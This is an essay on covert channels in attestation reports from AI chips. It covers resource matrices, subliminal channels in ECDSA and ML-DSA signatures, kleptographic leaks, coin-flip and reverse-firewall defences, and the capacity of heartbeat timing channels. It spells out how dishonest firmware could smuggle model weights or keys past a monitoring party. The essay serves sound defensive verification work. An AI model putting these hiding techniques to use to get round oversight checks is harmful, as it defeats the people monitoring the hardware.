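Kemmerer's example is a computer with shared files. One program may only read a certain file and another may only write to it, so the reader should not be able to send the writer anything. But the writer cannot lock a file that the reader has open. The reader can open the file to send a 1 or leave it closed to send a 0, and the writer gets the bit by trying to lock the file.

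The next table applies the method to a simplified AI chip whose reporting unit shares memory, clock and power with the workload. Entries in parentheses are indirect and come from Kemmerer's rule that if one operation reads something a second has modified, the first may also receive information about whatever the second read.

| Attribute | Run workload | Adjust clock | Build report | Receive report |
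|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | R | (R) | (R) | (R) |
| Memory traffic | M | | R | (R) |
| Power draw | (R), M | R | R | (R) |
| Clock speed | R | (R), M | R | (R) |
| Report contents | | | M | R |
| Time of sending | | | M | R |

The verifier's column starts with only two entries, for the report's contents and its arrival time. Applying the rule adds an R in every other row, including the weights. One obvious path is the report's power reading, which changes with the workload. Removing that reading doesn't close the channel. Higher power draw makes the chip lower its clock speed, which delays the report, and the verifier can see the delay. Memory traffic also delays the report if the reporting unit has to wait for memory access. The operator therefore has to control the sending time as well as the contents.

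Real chips may share more than this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that SEC2, one of the two processors that may produce the H100's attestation report, also handles encrypted data on its way to the GPU and has the keys to decrypt it. If SEC2 does produce the report, the reporting unit has direct access to workload data, and malicious firmware there wouldn't need to use power or clock speed.

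Kemmerer applied the method to a secure network device and found channels that could typically carry 20 bits per second, and up to 5,000 in the worst case. The designers then blocked or slowed them. But Kemmerer does not guarantee that the method finds every channel, and the last step, working out whether a suspicious row can be used as a channel, takes "imagination and insight".

The gaps are more serious for AI chips. Analysts can only list the resources they know about, and most of the H100's firmware is closed. Kemmerer warns that a written description of a system will not reveal every channel, since some appear only in the code, such as a list that causes an error when it reaches its maximum length. Kemmerer also assumed that only one program runs at a time, whereas a GPU does thousands of things at once.

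The method is also weak on timing channels. *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of UT Austin lecture notes on the method, says it doesn't work for them. That is a little too harsh, because Kemmerer gives criteria for timing channels and works through an example. But the example depends on adding two things to the table: a clock and an operation that lets a program give up its turn early. An analyst who hadn't already thought of timing would have left both out.

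Kemmerer's method also dismisses any channel between two parties who are already allowed to communicate, on the grounds that they don't need a hidden one. An operator must not follow this rule here, because a reporting link is a permitted connection and the rule, applied strictly, would dismiss the device's nonce, the opaque block and the signature. The matrix can show how secrets reach the report, but the operator still needs the field-by-field inventory to see how much hidden data the report can hold.

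### Encrypted reports

This all assumes that the operator can read the reports. Encryption protects them from outsiders on the network, but if only the verifier has the key, the operator sees only random-looking bytes. Every field could then carry hidden data, because a verifier that is spying is unlikely to object if the real report is missing. A report with 64 hashes and no opaque data is about 3.7 kilobytes long, so it could carry around 29,000 hidden bits instead of 640.

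The design goals in *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) series on AI chips with built-in compliance checks include confidential communication, the absence of surveillance backdoors, and the ability of third parties to verify the system. Petrie and Aarne would reconcile these goals with an open-source monitoring processor that anyone can audit. The goals no longer conflict if both sides trust the device that does the encrypting. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with such a processor built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Add-on devices would be quicker.

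A simpler solution is to sign reports on the chip and encrypt them only at the edge of the site. The signature already stops the operator from altering a report, and SPDM allows authentication without encryption. Nvidia lists eight SPDM commands for its network devices, and none of them sets up an encrypted session, so unencrypted attestation isn't unusual. The operator reads the signed report, checks it against the inventory, and encrypts it with its own equipment before sending it. The operator could still withhold a report, so the verifier has to treat a missing report as a possible violation.

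This arrangement suits an operator who fears spying. For a verifier who fears smuggling, the encryption keys are a problem, because an operator who can choose them freely can hide data in them. A fixed rule for generating keys would remove that choice but might let attackers predict the keys. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the two sides instead generate keys together using a coin-flip protocol, which produces random numbers that neither side can choose.

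The parties can also delay inspection. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the operator stores old session keys so that a verification facility can decrypt recorded traffic later. Similarly, the reporting device could give the operator each key a day after using it. The operator would then discover any report that broke the agreed format, but only after the data had left. That might deter a manufacturer who needs months to leak a model and has much to lose if caught, but it wouldn't protect an encryption key, which fits into the first report.

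Signing on the chip and encrypting at the edge seems clearly better for ordinary attestation, because the verifier has little reason to hide firmware hashes from the chip's owner. Delayed keys make more sense for measurements that a dishonest operator could use to evade the next check.

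## Hidden messages in signatures and random numbers

In a standard attestation reply, the device's nonce and the signature can together hide 640 bits. The operator cannot delete either one, because the verifier would then reject the report. Cryptographers have known about this problem since 1978, when it came up in a plan for counting nuclear missiles.

### A thousand silos

The United States once considered a protocol that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos, without learning which silos held them. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, describes the plan in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), and ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) adds details. Trucks would keep moving 100 missiles among the silos, mixed with dummy loads, so that a surprise attack would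 have to hit every silo. A sealed unit in each silo would detect whether a missile was there and answer Soviet queries with "missile" or "no missile".

The Soviets were to build the cryptographic module that authenticated the answers, because they would only believe answers that the Americans could not forge. The Americans needed to know that each answer contained only one bit. Simmons noticed that the module might be able to produce several valid authenticators for the same answer, and that which one it used could carry extra information. At first, each message could carry only a couple of hidden bits. But ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, so five messages with two hidden bits each could have revealed a missile's position.

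The National Security Agency (NSA), which had worked on the design, thought the trick worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. According to ScienceBlogs, the United States dropped the plan because of its cost, not the flaw. Simmons connected the plan with SALT II, the 1979 missile treaty, but one of the blog's readers doubts that SALT II limited Minuteman missiles. Simmons may have confused them with the later MX.

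An operator who has to accept a foreign-made reporting chip is in the same position as the Americans, because the other side supplies the cryptography and the host has to let its output through.

### The prisoners' problem

Simmons later restated the problem as a story about two prisoners in separate cells. They may write to each other only through a warden, who reads every letter. The warden allows this because he hopes to fool one of them with a forgery. The prisoners therefore insist on authenticating their letters, and the authentication gives them a place to hide an escape plan. Simmons called this hidden route a subliminal channel. If the verifier is spying through the chip, the chip and the verifier correspond to the prisoners and the operator to the warden.

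Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes a hidden channel that carries one bit per message. The device has two secret keys, and the warden has one public key that verifies messages secured with either. The device uses its first key to send a 0 and its second to send a 1. Both messages pass the warden's check, and he has no way to know that a second secret key exists.

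In that early form, if a message had r extra bits for authentication, hiding l bits among them left only r − l to protect against forgery. Digital signatures removed this tradeoff because they were longer than their security required. In the ElGamal scheme, published around the same time, the surplus was as long as the message.

### The signing equation

The US government's Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), proposed in 1991, derives from ElGamal's scheme, and ECDSA is the version of DSA that uses elliptic curves. To sign a report, the device computes the report's hash h and picks a secret random number k. It computes a second number, r, from k alone. Then it computes

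s = (h + r × d) / k  (mod n)

where d is the device's secret signing key and n is a fixed public number. "Mod n" means that the arithmetic wraps around at n, as hours do at twelve. The signature is the pair (r, s). Almost any k below n gives a valid signature, so the number of valid signatures for one report is astronomically large.

A receiver who knows d can rearrange the equation:

k = (h + r × d) / s  (mod n)

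The receiver knows every value on the right-hand side, so it can recover the exact k that the device used. As an example with small numbers, let n = 23, d = 7, h = 5 and r = 4. If the device picks k = 9, it gets s = 19, and the receiver puts 19 into the second equation to get 9. A dishonest device can therefore use encrypted data as k. This is called the broadband channel, and with a 384-bit n it carries almost 384 bits per signature.

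To use this bandwidth, the receiver needs the device's signing key, which would also let it forge the device's signatures. Simmons (1994), in *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA*, treats this as a serious drawback, and it is one between two human accomplices. It matters less when the receiver is the chip manufacturer, which could keep copies of the keys it installs or write firmware that generates keys it can reproduce. A regulator or rival state would need the manufacturer's help or some way to extract the key.

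Without the key, a device can still use the narrowband channel. It tries different values of k until some agreed digits of r, which anyone can see, match the bits to be sent. Sending b bits takes about 2ᵇ tries on average, so the channel carries roughly the logarithm of the work the device does, as Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues point out in *The Newton Channel*. At 1,000 tries per second, ten bits take about one second, 20 bits take 17 minutes and 30 bits take 12 days.

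A strict deadline for replies would not help much. Since r depends only on k and not on the report, a device can search for useful values while idle and store them. A device can also use the narrowband channel to set up the broadband one. At ten bits per report, it needs 39 reports to leak its own 384-bit signing key, and after that the receiver can read 384 bits from every signature. An operator should therefore plan for 384 bits per signature even if it trusts the manufacturer not to have kept the keys.

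Simmons had asked whether a broadband channel could exist without giving away the signing key, and Anderson and colleagues found one in ElGamal's original scheme. The number that scheme uses in place of n can have many small factors, and anyone can work out the part of k that corresponds to them. ElGamal signatures made with one set of numbers from an early DSA specification would have had a channel of about 352 bits that anyone could read. DSA avoids this because its n is prime. The n of the 384-bit curve that Nvidia uses is also prime.

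Simmons had called DSA "the most hospitable setting for subliminal communications discovered to date", and some people suspected that its designers had intended this. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design instead minimizes covert capacity. That is true of the channel they discovered, but the broadband channel remains.

### Signatures on Nvidia hardware

The figure of 384 bits assumes ECDSA signatures on the P-384 curve. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists this scheme for ConnectX network cards, BlueField processors and the NVLink6 switch, but doesn't cover GPUs. The GPUs probably use the same scheme. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* reports that the driver for H100-generation GPUs obtains signed measurements through a software library for SPDM, the reporting protocol that the network devices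 also use. If the GPUs use the same signature scheme too, their broadband channel is the same size.

Using the channel takes only a small change to the signing software. InfoconDB's *Making Use of the Subliminal Channel in DSA* describes a conference talk in which the speaker demonstrated this by altering GNU Privacy Guard, a widely used encryption program, so that its signatures leaked secret keys. There is no public evidence that Nvidia's firmware does anything similar, but an operator who sees only the signatures could not tell if it did.

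### Leaks that only the attacker can read

An engineer who takes a chip apart might find the secret that the device and its receiver share, and could then read the hidden data too. In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung showed how an attacker can prevent this, and named the subject kleptography. The device contains only the attacker's public key. It derives the k for its second signature from the k of its first, in a way that only the holder of the matching private key can repeat. The attacker works out the second k and solves the signing equation for the signing key, d. The key leaks through two normal-looking signatures, and an engineer who discovers the mechanism still cannot use it to find out what leaked.

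Signatures can leak secrets even when the signing code is sound, if the random number generator has a backdoor. The best-known suspected case is Dual EC DRBG, a generator that the US standards institute NIST approved in 2006 and withdrew in 2014. Cryptographers widely believe that the NSA holds a private key that lets it predict the generator's output. A device that took its k from such a generator would reveal its signing key to whoever held the generator's private key.

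In 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, Mihir Bellare, Kenneth Paterson and Phillip Rogaway studied a more general threat, which they called an algorithm-substitution attack. Someone replaces an encryption program with another that accepts the same inputs and produces valid outputs. They showed that the replacement can leak the user's key whenever the scheme uses fresh randomness. The replacement program encrypts the same message repeatedly until a secret function of the output equals the next bit of the key, which takes two tries on average. The same method works on randomized signatures. Leaking one bit per report would reveal a 384-bit signing key after 384 reports, or about six and a half hours at one report a minute.

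Nobody without the attacker's secret can distinguish outputs that carry hidden messages from normal ones, however many they collect. Statistical tests on signatures are therefore close to useless against a competent attacker. The operator has to either stop the device from choosing its own random values or find a way to repeat its calculation.

### Deterministic signing and late keys

A device can compute k from the signing key and the report with a fixed formula instead of picking it at random. RFC 6979, published in 2013, specifies such a formula for DSA and ECDSA. It was a response to bad random number generators, which can produce the same k twice. Two different messages signed with the same k reveal the signing key, which is how Sony lost the key that protected the PlayStation 3.

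An honest device computes k with the formula and doesn't choose it. But signatures made with a random k pass the same check, and only someone with the signing key can confirm that the device used the formula. The verifier won't give the operator that key, because the operator could then forge reports. Asking the device to sign the same report twice is a weak test, since a dishonest device can follow its own fixed rule and produce the same signature both times.

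The operator could instead get the key after it has expired. Simmons describes this arrangement for treaty monitoring systems in which the same secret key both encrypts and decrypts. The host receives each key immediately after the exchange that used it, so it can check that message but can no longer forge it. An AI chip could similarly use a new attestation key every day and release the old one once the verifier confirms that it has all of the previous day's reports. The operator would then recompute every signature and compare it with the original, byte by byte.

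This would catch any departure from the formula, but up to a day late. Like delayed decryption of reports, it therefore protects weights much better than it protects encryption keys. Its drawbacks are that every new attestation key needs a certificate, and that a device that can choose among possible new keys can hide a few bits in the choice. It also conflicts with the normal practice of building security hardware so that signing keys never leave it.

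### Unique signatures

Some schemes, such as RSA with fixed padding, allow only one valid signature for each message and public key. The RSA signer raises the padded hash to a secret power, and anyone can reverse this step with the public key and check that the result matches the padded hash. BLS, which uses elliptic curves, also has unique signatures. The operator needs no secret and no delay, because the ordinary signature check also confirms that the device could not have produced a different valid signature for that message.

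Giuseppe Ateniese, Bernardo Magri and Daniele Venturi proved in 2015 that unique signatures resist substitution attacks as long as the altered device always produces valid signatures. A device that sometimes sends an invalid signature or none at all can still send a bit that way, so the operator has to block invalid signatures and count failures against the leakage budget.

A unique signature also doesn't stop a device from hiding data elsewhere in the report, including in its own nonce. A device that creates a new RSA key can hide data in the public key too.

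### Choosing the random number together

A randomized scheme is acceptable if the device doesn't control the randomness. The basic tool is the coin-flip protocol, which Manuel Blum devised in the early 1980s for two distrustful people talking by telephone. One person picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it, such as a hash of the number and some random padding. The commitment fixes the number without revealing it. The other person then announces a number, the first reveals theirs, and they add the two. The sum is random if either number is random.

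For ECDSA, the operator can put a small box between the chip and the outside world:

1. The box picks a random number b and sends the chip a commitment to it.
2. The chip picks a random number a and sends the box A, a public value from which nobody can feasibly compute a.
3. The box reveals b, and the chip checks it against the commitment.
4. The chip signs with k = a + b. The box can compute the correct r from A and b, and it blocks the report if the r in the signature is different.

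The verifier receives only the finished signature. Even if it has the signing key and recovers k, k is the sum of a and a random number that only the box and the chip have, so it reveals nothing about a. The box never obtains the signing key, so it cannot forge reports. The chip can still hide one bit by choosing between s and n − s, since ECDSA accepts both. The box can prevent this by always sending the smaller of the two.

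Some Bitcoin wallets, including the BitBox02 and Blockstream's Jade, use a similar protocol. Their owners worry that a malicious wallet could leak the keys to their money through its signatures, which is the same problem on a smaller scale.

The chip can still manipulate r by selectively refusing to sign. If every refusal led to a new a and b, the chip could steer one bit of r with about one refusal. A retry should therefore reuse exactly the same report, a, and b. Reusing a with a different b would produce two signatures that together reveal the signing key to the operator.

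Who should control the box depends on the threat. An operator who fears spying can run it alone, but one who wants to smuggle data could tell an accomplice every b. To prevent that, the verifier must also contribute to the random number, or both parties must trust the box. A simpler version of the protocol, with an ordinary hash as the chip's commitment, would keep hidden messages out of the nonce. SPDM has no messages for either version, so DMTF or the manufacturer would have to add them.

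### Reverse firewalls

In 2015 Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz proposed the cryptographic reverse firewall, which protects users from their own computers. It sits on the computer's connection and alters outgoing messages so that a compromised computer cannot leak anything through them. It holds none of the user's secrets, and it doesn't make an uncompromised computer work less well or less securely. A malicious firewall could block traffic, but would otherwise leave the user no worse off than having no firewall.

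With a suitable signature scheme, the firewall can replace each valid signature with a different, randomly chosen valid signature for the same report. This removes anything the device hid in its choice of signature, without needing the device's cooperation. Ateniese, Magri and Venturi proved that this works for schemes whose signatures anyone can re-randomize. ECDSA isn't such a scheme, because without the key a firewall can only swap s for n − s, which removes just one bit out of 384. For current AI chips, the coin-flip version is the realistic option, even though it needs new firmware.

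### The move to post-quantum signatures

RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and ECDSA and BLS rely on a related problem about elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could solve both, so NIST has published replacements that rely on different mathematics. The switch to these replacements was already planned, but it became more urgent in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether P-384 is affected. They said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

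Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had backed the US government's call for a faster move.

Moving AI chips to post-quantum signatures is particularly urgent. Someone who could compute a chip's signing key from its public key could forge its compliance reports, and could also read the broadband channel in every report they had saved without the manufacturer's help. New firmware alone might not fix this, because a chip whose built-in identity is an elliptic-curve key can authenticate a new post-quantum key only while people still trust the old one. Verifiers should therefore register new keys before anyone breaks the old scheme. Chips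 that cannot run a post-quantum scheme will need a device beside them to sign their reports.

The likely successor to ECDSA is ML-DSA, which NIST standardized in 2024. It deals with forgery but makes the subliminal channel much larger. An ML-DSA signature consists mostly of a long list of numbers:

response = mask + challenge × key

The mask is a list of secret random numbers and has the same role as k. The challenge comes from a hash of the report and a value derived from the mask. In ML-DSA-87, the largest version, the mask has 1,792 numbers, each with about a million possible values (20 bits). A receiver with the signing key can subtract the last term and recover the whole mask, which holds almost 36,000 bits, compared with 384 bits for P-384. If 100,000 chips each sent one such signature a day, they could leak the compressed 70-billion-parameter model in about 20 days instead of five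 years.

The receiver may not need the key. The product of challenge and key changes each number in the mask by at most 120, so the leading digits of the response are nearly always those of the mask. A rough calculation from the standard's parameters suggests that a dishonest device could hide more than 20,000 bits per signature where a receiver without the key could read them. That would be a much larger channel than the one Anderson and colleagues found in ElGamal's scheme.

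An honest device generates the mask from a hash and so has no direct control over it. ML-DSA can do this in two modes. The default mode, which NIST calls hedged, adds 32 fresh random bytes to the hash input, and the deterministic mode replaces them with zeros. The signature check is the same for both, so the verifier and the operator cannot tell which mode a device used, or whether it generated the mask honestly.

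The two parties may well disagree about whether to use hedged or deterministic signatures. NIST prefers hedged signatures because devices that sign deterministically are easier to attack by measuring their power use or deliberately causing errors. The operator physically holds the chips, so the verifier has good reason to worry about such attacks. But deterministic signatures are the ones the operator could recompute exactly after receiving an expired key. Changing keys daily would help both sides, since the operator would have only a day to extract a key while it was still worth stealing.

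The other remedies carry over less well to ML-DSA. Its signatures are not unique, and adding two random numbers, as in the ECDSA protocol, is harder because the mask has to stay within strict limits. The device also discards attempts that would reveal something about the key. ML-DSA-87 needs about four attempts on average, so a dishonest device can pass off extra attempts as normal ones.

An older family of post-quantum signatures might suit reporting better. LMS, which NIST approved in 2020, uses only hashes, and its public key fixes nearly everything a signature can contain. The exceptions are a 32-byte random value and the number of the one-time key that the device uses. If the parties fixed the random value by rule and required the device to use its keys in order, each report would have only one acceptable signature. A key that can sign about a million reports would last two years at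 one report a minute. However, the device must never use the same one-time key twice, which is hard to guarantee in hardware that can lose power or restore an old state. Fixing the random value would also depart from the standard, so cryptographers should examine the change before anyone relies on it.

Owners need to be able to replace a chip's signature scheme without replacing the chip, because a chip may stay in service for years and someone may find a weakness in the scheme during that time. For example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, though HAWK was not in use.

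Sites can also send out fewer signatures. A device that both sides trust can check the chips' signatures inside the site and sign one daily summary with ML-DSA-87. The signature on that summary can hide at most 36,000 bits, far below the budget of 64 million bits a day that keeps the 70-billion-parameter model safe for three years. Even a very leaky signature scheme is therefore tolerable for protecting that model when one device signs instead of 100,000.

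## Calculating how much a channel can carry

The field inventory gives a first estimate of capacity, which is enough for most fields of an attestation report. Noisy sensor readings, slightly late heartbeats and missing reports require information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*.

### Counting distinguishable reports

If a report can take M forms that the receiver can tell apart, it can carry at most log₂ M bits. Shannon preferred a logarithm to a plain count because it matches how people think about storage. Two punched cards should hold twice as much as one, even though the number of patterns is squared.

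For example, a report might contain a temperature with 21 plausible values, a flag with two, and a block whose length can take 1,025 values. The report can then take 21 × 2 × 1,025 = 43,050 forms, so it can carry 15.4 bits, the sum of 4.4, 1 and 10. If some combinations would look wrong, the figure is lower, but the sum is a safe upper limit. Fractions of a bit add up over many reports. Ten temperature readings can take 21¹⁰ forms, enough for 43 whole bits, while a sender who encoded each reading separately would fit only 4 whole bits in each, or 40 in total.

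The sender reaches log₂ M only by using all the forms equally often. Otherwise, the right measure is entropy, the average surprise in a report. A form that occurs with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so the entropy is

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

where the sum runs over all the forms. Consider a flag that may signal a fault in only 1% of reports. A fault carries 6.64 bits of surprise, but the usual "no fault" carries just 0.0145. The average is 0.081 bits, compared with 1 bit for a flag that the sender can set freely.

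### Noise

Digital fields normally arrive exactly as the device sent them, so noise rarely helps with those. It does help when the receiver has to read something blurred, such as an arrival time. Let X be what the sender puts in and Y what the receiver gets. The mutual information is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the receiver's remaining uncertainty about X after seeing Y. The capacity is the highest mutual information that the sender can achieve by choosing how often to use each input. Shannon proved that suitable codes can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below capacity, and that no code can do this above it.

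Suppose a device hides one bit in the last digit of each temperature it reports, and sensor noise flips a quarter of these bits. The receiver still gets three quarters of the bits right but has no way to identify them, so the capacity falls to 0.19 bits per reading. If noise flips half of the bits, the capacity is zero.

When a sender signals by withholding reports, noise affects only one of the two signals. A withheld heartbeat always leaves a gap, but the network may lose a heartbeat that was sent, so a gap can also be an accident. Engineers call this a Z-channel. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) analyses one in a database where every user has to approve an update. One user can send a 1 by blocking the update, but an attempt to send a 0 fails if anybody else blocks it.

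For most noisy channels, no simple formula gives the capacity, and analysts use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Blahut (1972), in *Computation of channel capacity and rate-distortion functions*, describes it as a repeated adjustment of the input probabilities, and Suguru Arimoto found it independently. It needs only a table of P(y|x), the probability of each output y for each input x:

1. Start with all inputs equally likely and calculate the probability P(y) of each output.
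2. Give each input a score, Σ P(y|x) × log₂(P(y|x) / P(y)), which measures how much its outputs stand out from the average.
3. Multiply each input's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new probabilities, updating P(y) each time.

In every round, the highest score is an upper limit on the capacity. For example, on a poor link that loses one heartbeat in five, sending scores 0.483 and withholding scores 0.737 in the first round. In the second, the scores are 0.573 and 0.655, and both then converge to the capacity, 0.618 bits per heartbeat. A defender can stop calculating as soon as the highest score is below the leakage budget.

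Capacity per second is the mutual information divided by the average time per signal, again at the sender's best choice of inputs. Moskowitz and Kang point out that a defender can therefore reduce capacity by slowing the signals or adding noise, but that both can hurt honest users. In their database, the system could add noise by making users refuse updates at random. With 13 other users who each refuse 10% of the time, capacity falls from 1 bit per update to 0.15, but an ordinary update then needs almost five attempts. If they refuse 20% of the time, capacity falls to 0.03 bits and an update needs 28 attempts. Moskowitz and Kang conclude that many practical systems can never be completely free of covert channels, and DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, considers this reasonable.

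Security documents often call a channel's capacity its bandwidth. Moskowitz and Kang object to this because a signal's bandwidth is the range of frequencies it occupies, and a channel's capacity also depends on power and noise.

### Gaps between messages

A sender can hide data in the length of the gaps between messages, but long gaps use up time. Shannon worked out the capacity of channels whose symbols take different lengths of time, using the telegraph's dots, dashes and spaces as an example.

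Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the gaps that the sender can use, and let N(t) be the number of different sequences of gaps that last exactly t. Every sequence ends with one of the allowed gaps, so

N(t) = N(t − t₁) + N(t − t₂) + …

In the long run, N(t) grows by a constant factor X per unit of time. Replacing N(t) with Xᵗ and dividing both sides by Xᵗ gives

X^(−t₁) + X^(−t₂) + … = 1

The capacity is log₂ of the largest root X, in bits per unit of time.

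If the gaps are 1 and 2 units long, N(t) is the sum of the previous two values: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. Ten units of time allow 89 sequences. The equation becomes X² = X + 1, so X is the golden ratio, 1.618, and the capacity is 0.694 bits per unit of time.

With gaps of 1 or 2 units, the channel can carry at most 0.694 bits per unit, which the sender reaches by choosing the short gap 62% of the time. Choosing both gaps equally often gives only 0.667, because each gap then carries one bit and lasts 1.5 units on average. Dividing one bit by the length of the shortest gap gives 1 bit per unit, which is too high. According to *An Information Theoretic Study of Timing Side Channels in Two-user Schedulers* (2013), Millen proved that 0.694 is also the maximum rate, in bits per turn, between programs that take turns on a processor.

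*Simple Timing Channels* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1994) fixed a flaw in Shannon's proof, which assumed that N(t), the number of sequences lasting t units, grows steadily. With gaps of 2 and 4, for example, no sequence lasts an odd number of units, so N(t) drops to zero at every odd t. Shannon's capacity formula still holds in such cases. The paper also proved that if every gap is a whole number of clock ticks, the capacity is always below 1 bit per tick. This makes sense, since in each tick a message either arrives or doesn't.

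But a tick can be very short. In one of their examples, a program answers in 1 or 2 milliseconds depending on whether someone else is using it, and this channel can carry 694 bits per second on an otherwise quiet machine.

Even on a slow schedule, a small timing tolerance can let too much data through. If a heartbeat may come either 60 or 61 seconds after the last one, the formula gives about 1,430 bits a day. That is more than twice the daily limit of 640 bits per chip that would keep the compressed 70-billion-parameter model safe for three years. If the gap can be any whole number of milliseconds between 60 and 61 seconds, the channel carries about 14,200 bits a day.

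### Random delay

One defence is to delay each report by a random amount, though this works less well than one might expect. A constant delay is useless, because if every report leaves exactly an hour late, the gaps between them stay the same.

The standard model is a queue. Reports line up at a device, such as a gateway that checks and encrypts them, and the device takes a random time to process each one. The sender decides when reports join the queue, and the receiver sees when they leave. *Bits through queues* (Anantharam and Verdú, 1996) calculated the capacity of this channel. For a given average processing time, the capacity is lowest when the times follow an exponential distribution, in which the time remaining never depends on the time already spent. Even then, the channel can carry 1/e nats (0.53 bits) per average processing time, or about 46,000 bits a day if the average is one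 second.

To reach this rate, the sender has to send a report every 2.7 seconds. If it has to average λ reports per second through a queue that can process μ per second, the capacity with exponential processing times is

C(λ) = λ × log₂(μ/λ)

in bits per second. For one heartbeat a minute and an average processing time of 10 seconds, μ/λ is 6 and each heartbeat carries 2.6 bits, or 3,700 bits a day. This assumes that the sender can vary the gaps freely as long as they average a minute. Getting down to 640 bits a day would take an average processing time of 44 seconds. Honest heartbeats, sent exactly once a minute, would then spend about a minute and a half in the queue.

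A cleverer pattern of extra delays doesn't necessarily help. *Robust decoding for timing channels* (Sundaresan and Verdú, 2000) considers a device that adds arbitrary delays to the normal processing times, subject to a limit on the average delay. The sender can still send at least 0.53 bits per average total processing time. If normal processing takes one second and the device adds nine more on average, that is at least about 4,600 bits a day.

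A better use of the delay is to hold reports until a set time. *An information-theoretic and game-theoretic study of timing channels* (Giles and Hajek, 2002) treats the sender and the delaying device as opponents in a game, with limits on how long or how much the device can hold back. In an earlier dissertation with the same title, Giles (2000) found that devices perform well when they release messages in batches at regular intervals. Engineers call this retiming when the schedule is fixed.

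Retiming alone still lets a sender hide one bit per time slot if the sender can choose whether to fill the slot. The reporting rules must therefore also require a message in every slot. They must fix the size of each batch too, as Cankaya and colleagues propose for AI data centres.

Acknowledgements complicate the calculation because the sender learns from them when earlier reports left the queue. Anantharam and Verdú found that this knowledge doesn't increase the capacity when processing times are exponentially distributed. Aptel and Tchamkerten (2017), in *Bits Through Queues With Feedback*, proved that it does for some other distributions, such as when processing takes either one or two units of time with equal probability. The capacity with acknowledgements is the safer figure for a defender to use because it is never lower than the capacity without them, and it is also easier to calculate.

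Reports can hide data in their contents as well as their timing. Aptel and Tchamkerten restate Anantharam and Verdú's result that, at a given reporting rate, the total capacity is the timing capacity plus the number of reports times the hidden bits in each. A heartbeat with a 384-bit channel in its signature and 2.6 bits in its timing can carry about 387 bits, so fixing the timing achieves little until the designer has dealt with the signature.

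### One heartbeat a minute

A chip that hides nothing in the contents of its heartbeats can still send data through their timing. Suppose it must send one heartbeat every minute but can choose the moment, and the receiver can time each arrival to within 30 milliseconds. Each minute then has 2,000 slots, so a heartbeat can carry log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits. The gap formula isn't needed, because each heartbeat takes one minute whichever slot the sender picks.

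Blurring the arrival times helps only a little. If network delays spread each arrival evenly over 20 neighbouring slots, the sender can still use about 100 positions that the receiver won't confuse. Choosing among them conveys 6.6 bits, so spreading each arrival over 20 times as many slots reduces the capacity by only 40%.

With retiming, a device on the link releases every heartbeat at the same point in the minute, so the receiver can learn only from which heartbeats are missing. If the rules allow 1% to be missing, the capacity is at most the entropy of an event with 1% probability, which is 0.081 bits per heartbeat. At one heartbeat a minute, that is 116 bits a day per chip, or 11.6 million bits a day for 100,000 chips.

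| Rule | Bits per heartbeat | Bits per chip per day | Bits per day, 100,000 chips | Time to leak the compressed 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 2,000 slots | 11 | 15,800 | 1.6 billion | 44 days |
| Fixed time, 1% may be missing | 0.081 | 116 | 11.6 million | 16 years |
| The same, but the network causes half the gaps | 0.036 | 51 | 5.1 million | 37 years |
| Fixed time, 0.1% may be missing | 0.011 | 16 | 1.6 million | 117 years |

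The 1% rule uses 18% of the site's budget of 64 million bits a day. It lets each chip miss about 14 of its 1,440 daily heartbeats, and each gap carries about 8 bits because the sender can choose when it happens. Allowing a tenth as many gaps cuts the capacity only to a seventh, because each gap carries more information when gaps are rarer.

A rule based on real failures could be much stricter. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, using data from Meta's training of Llama 3. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have 48 failures a day. A failed chip usually stays silent until someone restarts or replaces it, whereas a sender hiding data would prefer many short gaps spread over the day.

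The verifier could therefore allow 48 outages a day and treat any further gap as a violation. A dishonest sender could still choose which chips go silent, in which minute, and for how many minutes, up to a day. Those choices could carry about 1,600 bits a day for the whole site, 7,000 times less than under the 1% rule. The link would need a way to resend heartbeats that the network loses, or honest operators would often break the rule.

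### Short secrets

Capacity is a long-run average, which makes it a poor guide to short messages. Moskowitz and Kang illustrate this with a channel that takes 1 tick to send its first bit, 2 ticks for the second, 4 for the third, and so on. Its capacity is zero, because the average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer. But it sends the first four bits without error in 15 ticks.

An AI chip could leak secrets through a channel with zero capacity. Suppose a chip sends a certificate with 1,000 bytes of free text when it is installed, and has no choice in what it sends after that. The channel's capacity is zero because capacity is a long-run average rate, but the certificate has room for 31 encryption keys of 256 bits each.

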